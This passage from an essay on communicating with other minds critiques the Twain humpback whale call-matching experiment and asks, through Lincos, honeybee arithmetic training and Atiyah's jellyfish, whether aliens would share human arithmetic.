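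The matching is weaker evidence than it looks, because after the first three playbacks the experimenters timed the recording in response to Twain's calls. If she had called at a steady rate and they had kept pace with her, the gaps would have matched without her adjusting her timing. A better experiment would have the computer play some calls at fixed times and test whether she adjusted to them.

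It is also unclear whether Twain was communicating with people. *Caller identification and characterization of individual humpback whale acoustic behaviour* found that humpbacks regularly call back and forth at intervals of 100 seconds or less. Twain made 36 calls in 20 minutes, or one every 33 seconds, which fits that pattern, so she may have been answering what she took to be another whale. The recording could have been her own voice, since she was in the group that was recorded. McCowan and colleagues also played 15 archived whups on other days and got no such response, so this was their only success in many attempts.

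As a rehearsal, the exchange is most useful for what it suggests about rewards. Twain got no food for calling, only another call. If a reply is enough to keep a social animal answering, a tester who knows nothing else about what a subject wants could try replying. Twain lost interest after a while, possibly because the speaker always played the same call. McCowan and colleagues recommend changing both the sound and its timing in response to the animal.

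### Would aliens share our arithmetic?

Freudenthal assumed that anyone who received his message would recognise numbers. Minsky argued that any evolving intelligence would come across arithmetic, and some researchers have looked for supporting evidence in bees.

In 2019 Scarlett Howard and her colleagues trained 14 honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. Each bee saw a group of coloured shapes at the entrance. If the shapes were blue, sugar water was behind the option with one more shape, and if they were yellow, it was behind the option with one fewer. After 100 trials, the bees chose correctly between about 63% and 72% of the time in tests where the entrance showed a number of shapes they hadn't seen there in training. Howard and colleagues have since argued that if species as distant as bees and humans can both do arithmetic, it may be a good basis for a language to share with extraterrestrials.

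A bee could have passed the test without adding or subtracting, by learning to choose the option that looked slightly fuller than the blue group or slightly emptier than the yellow one. Even if the bees did use numbers, people chose the problem and rewarded the right answers. The experiment shows that bees can learn a rule from our arithmetic, but a receiver of Lincos would need to already know arithmetic.

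Bees and humans also live among things worth counting, such as flowers and rivals. The mathematician Michael Atiyah imagined an intelligent jellyfish alone in the depths of the Pacific, feeling only the water's movement, temperature and pressure. It would have nothing to count, and he thought its mathematics might have no whole numbers. This is a good objection to the idea that every mind has arithmetic. It is a weaker objection to Lincos, because a mind with nothing to count is unlikely to build the radio telescope it would need to receive a message.
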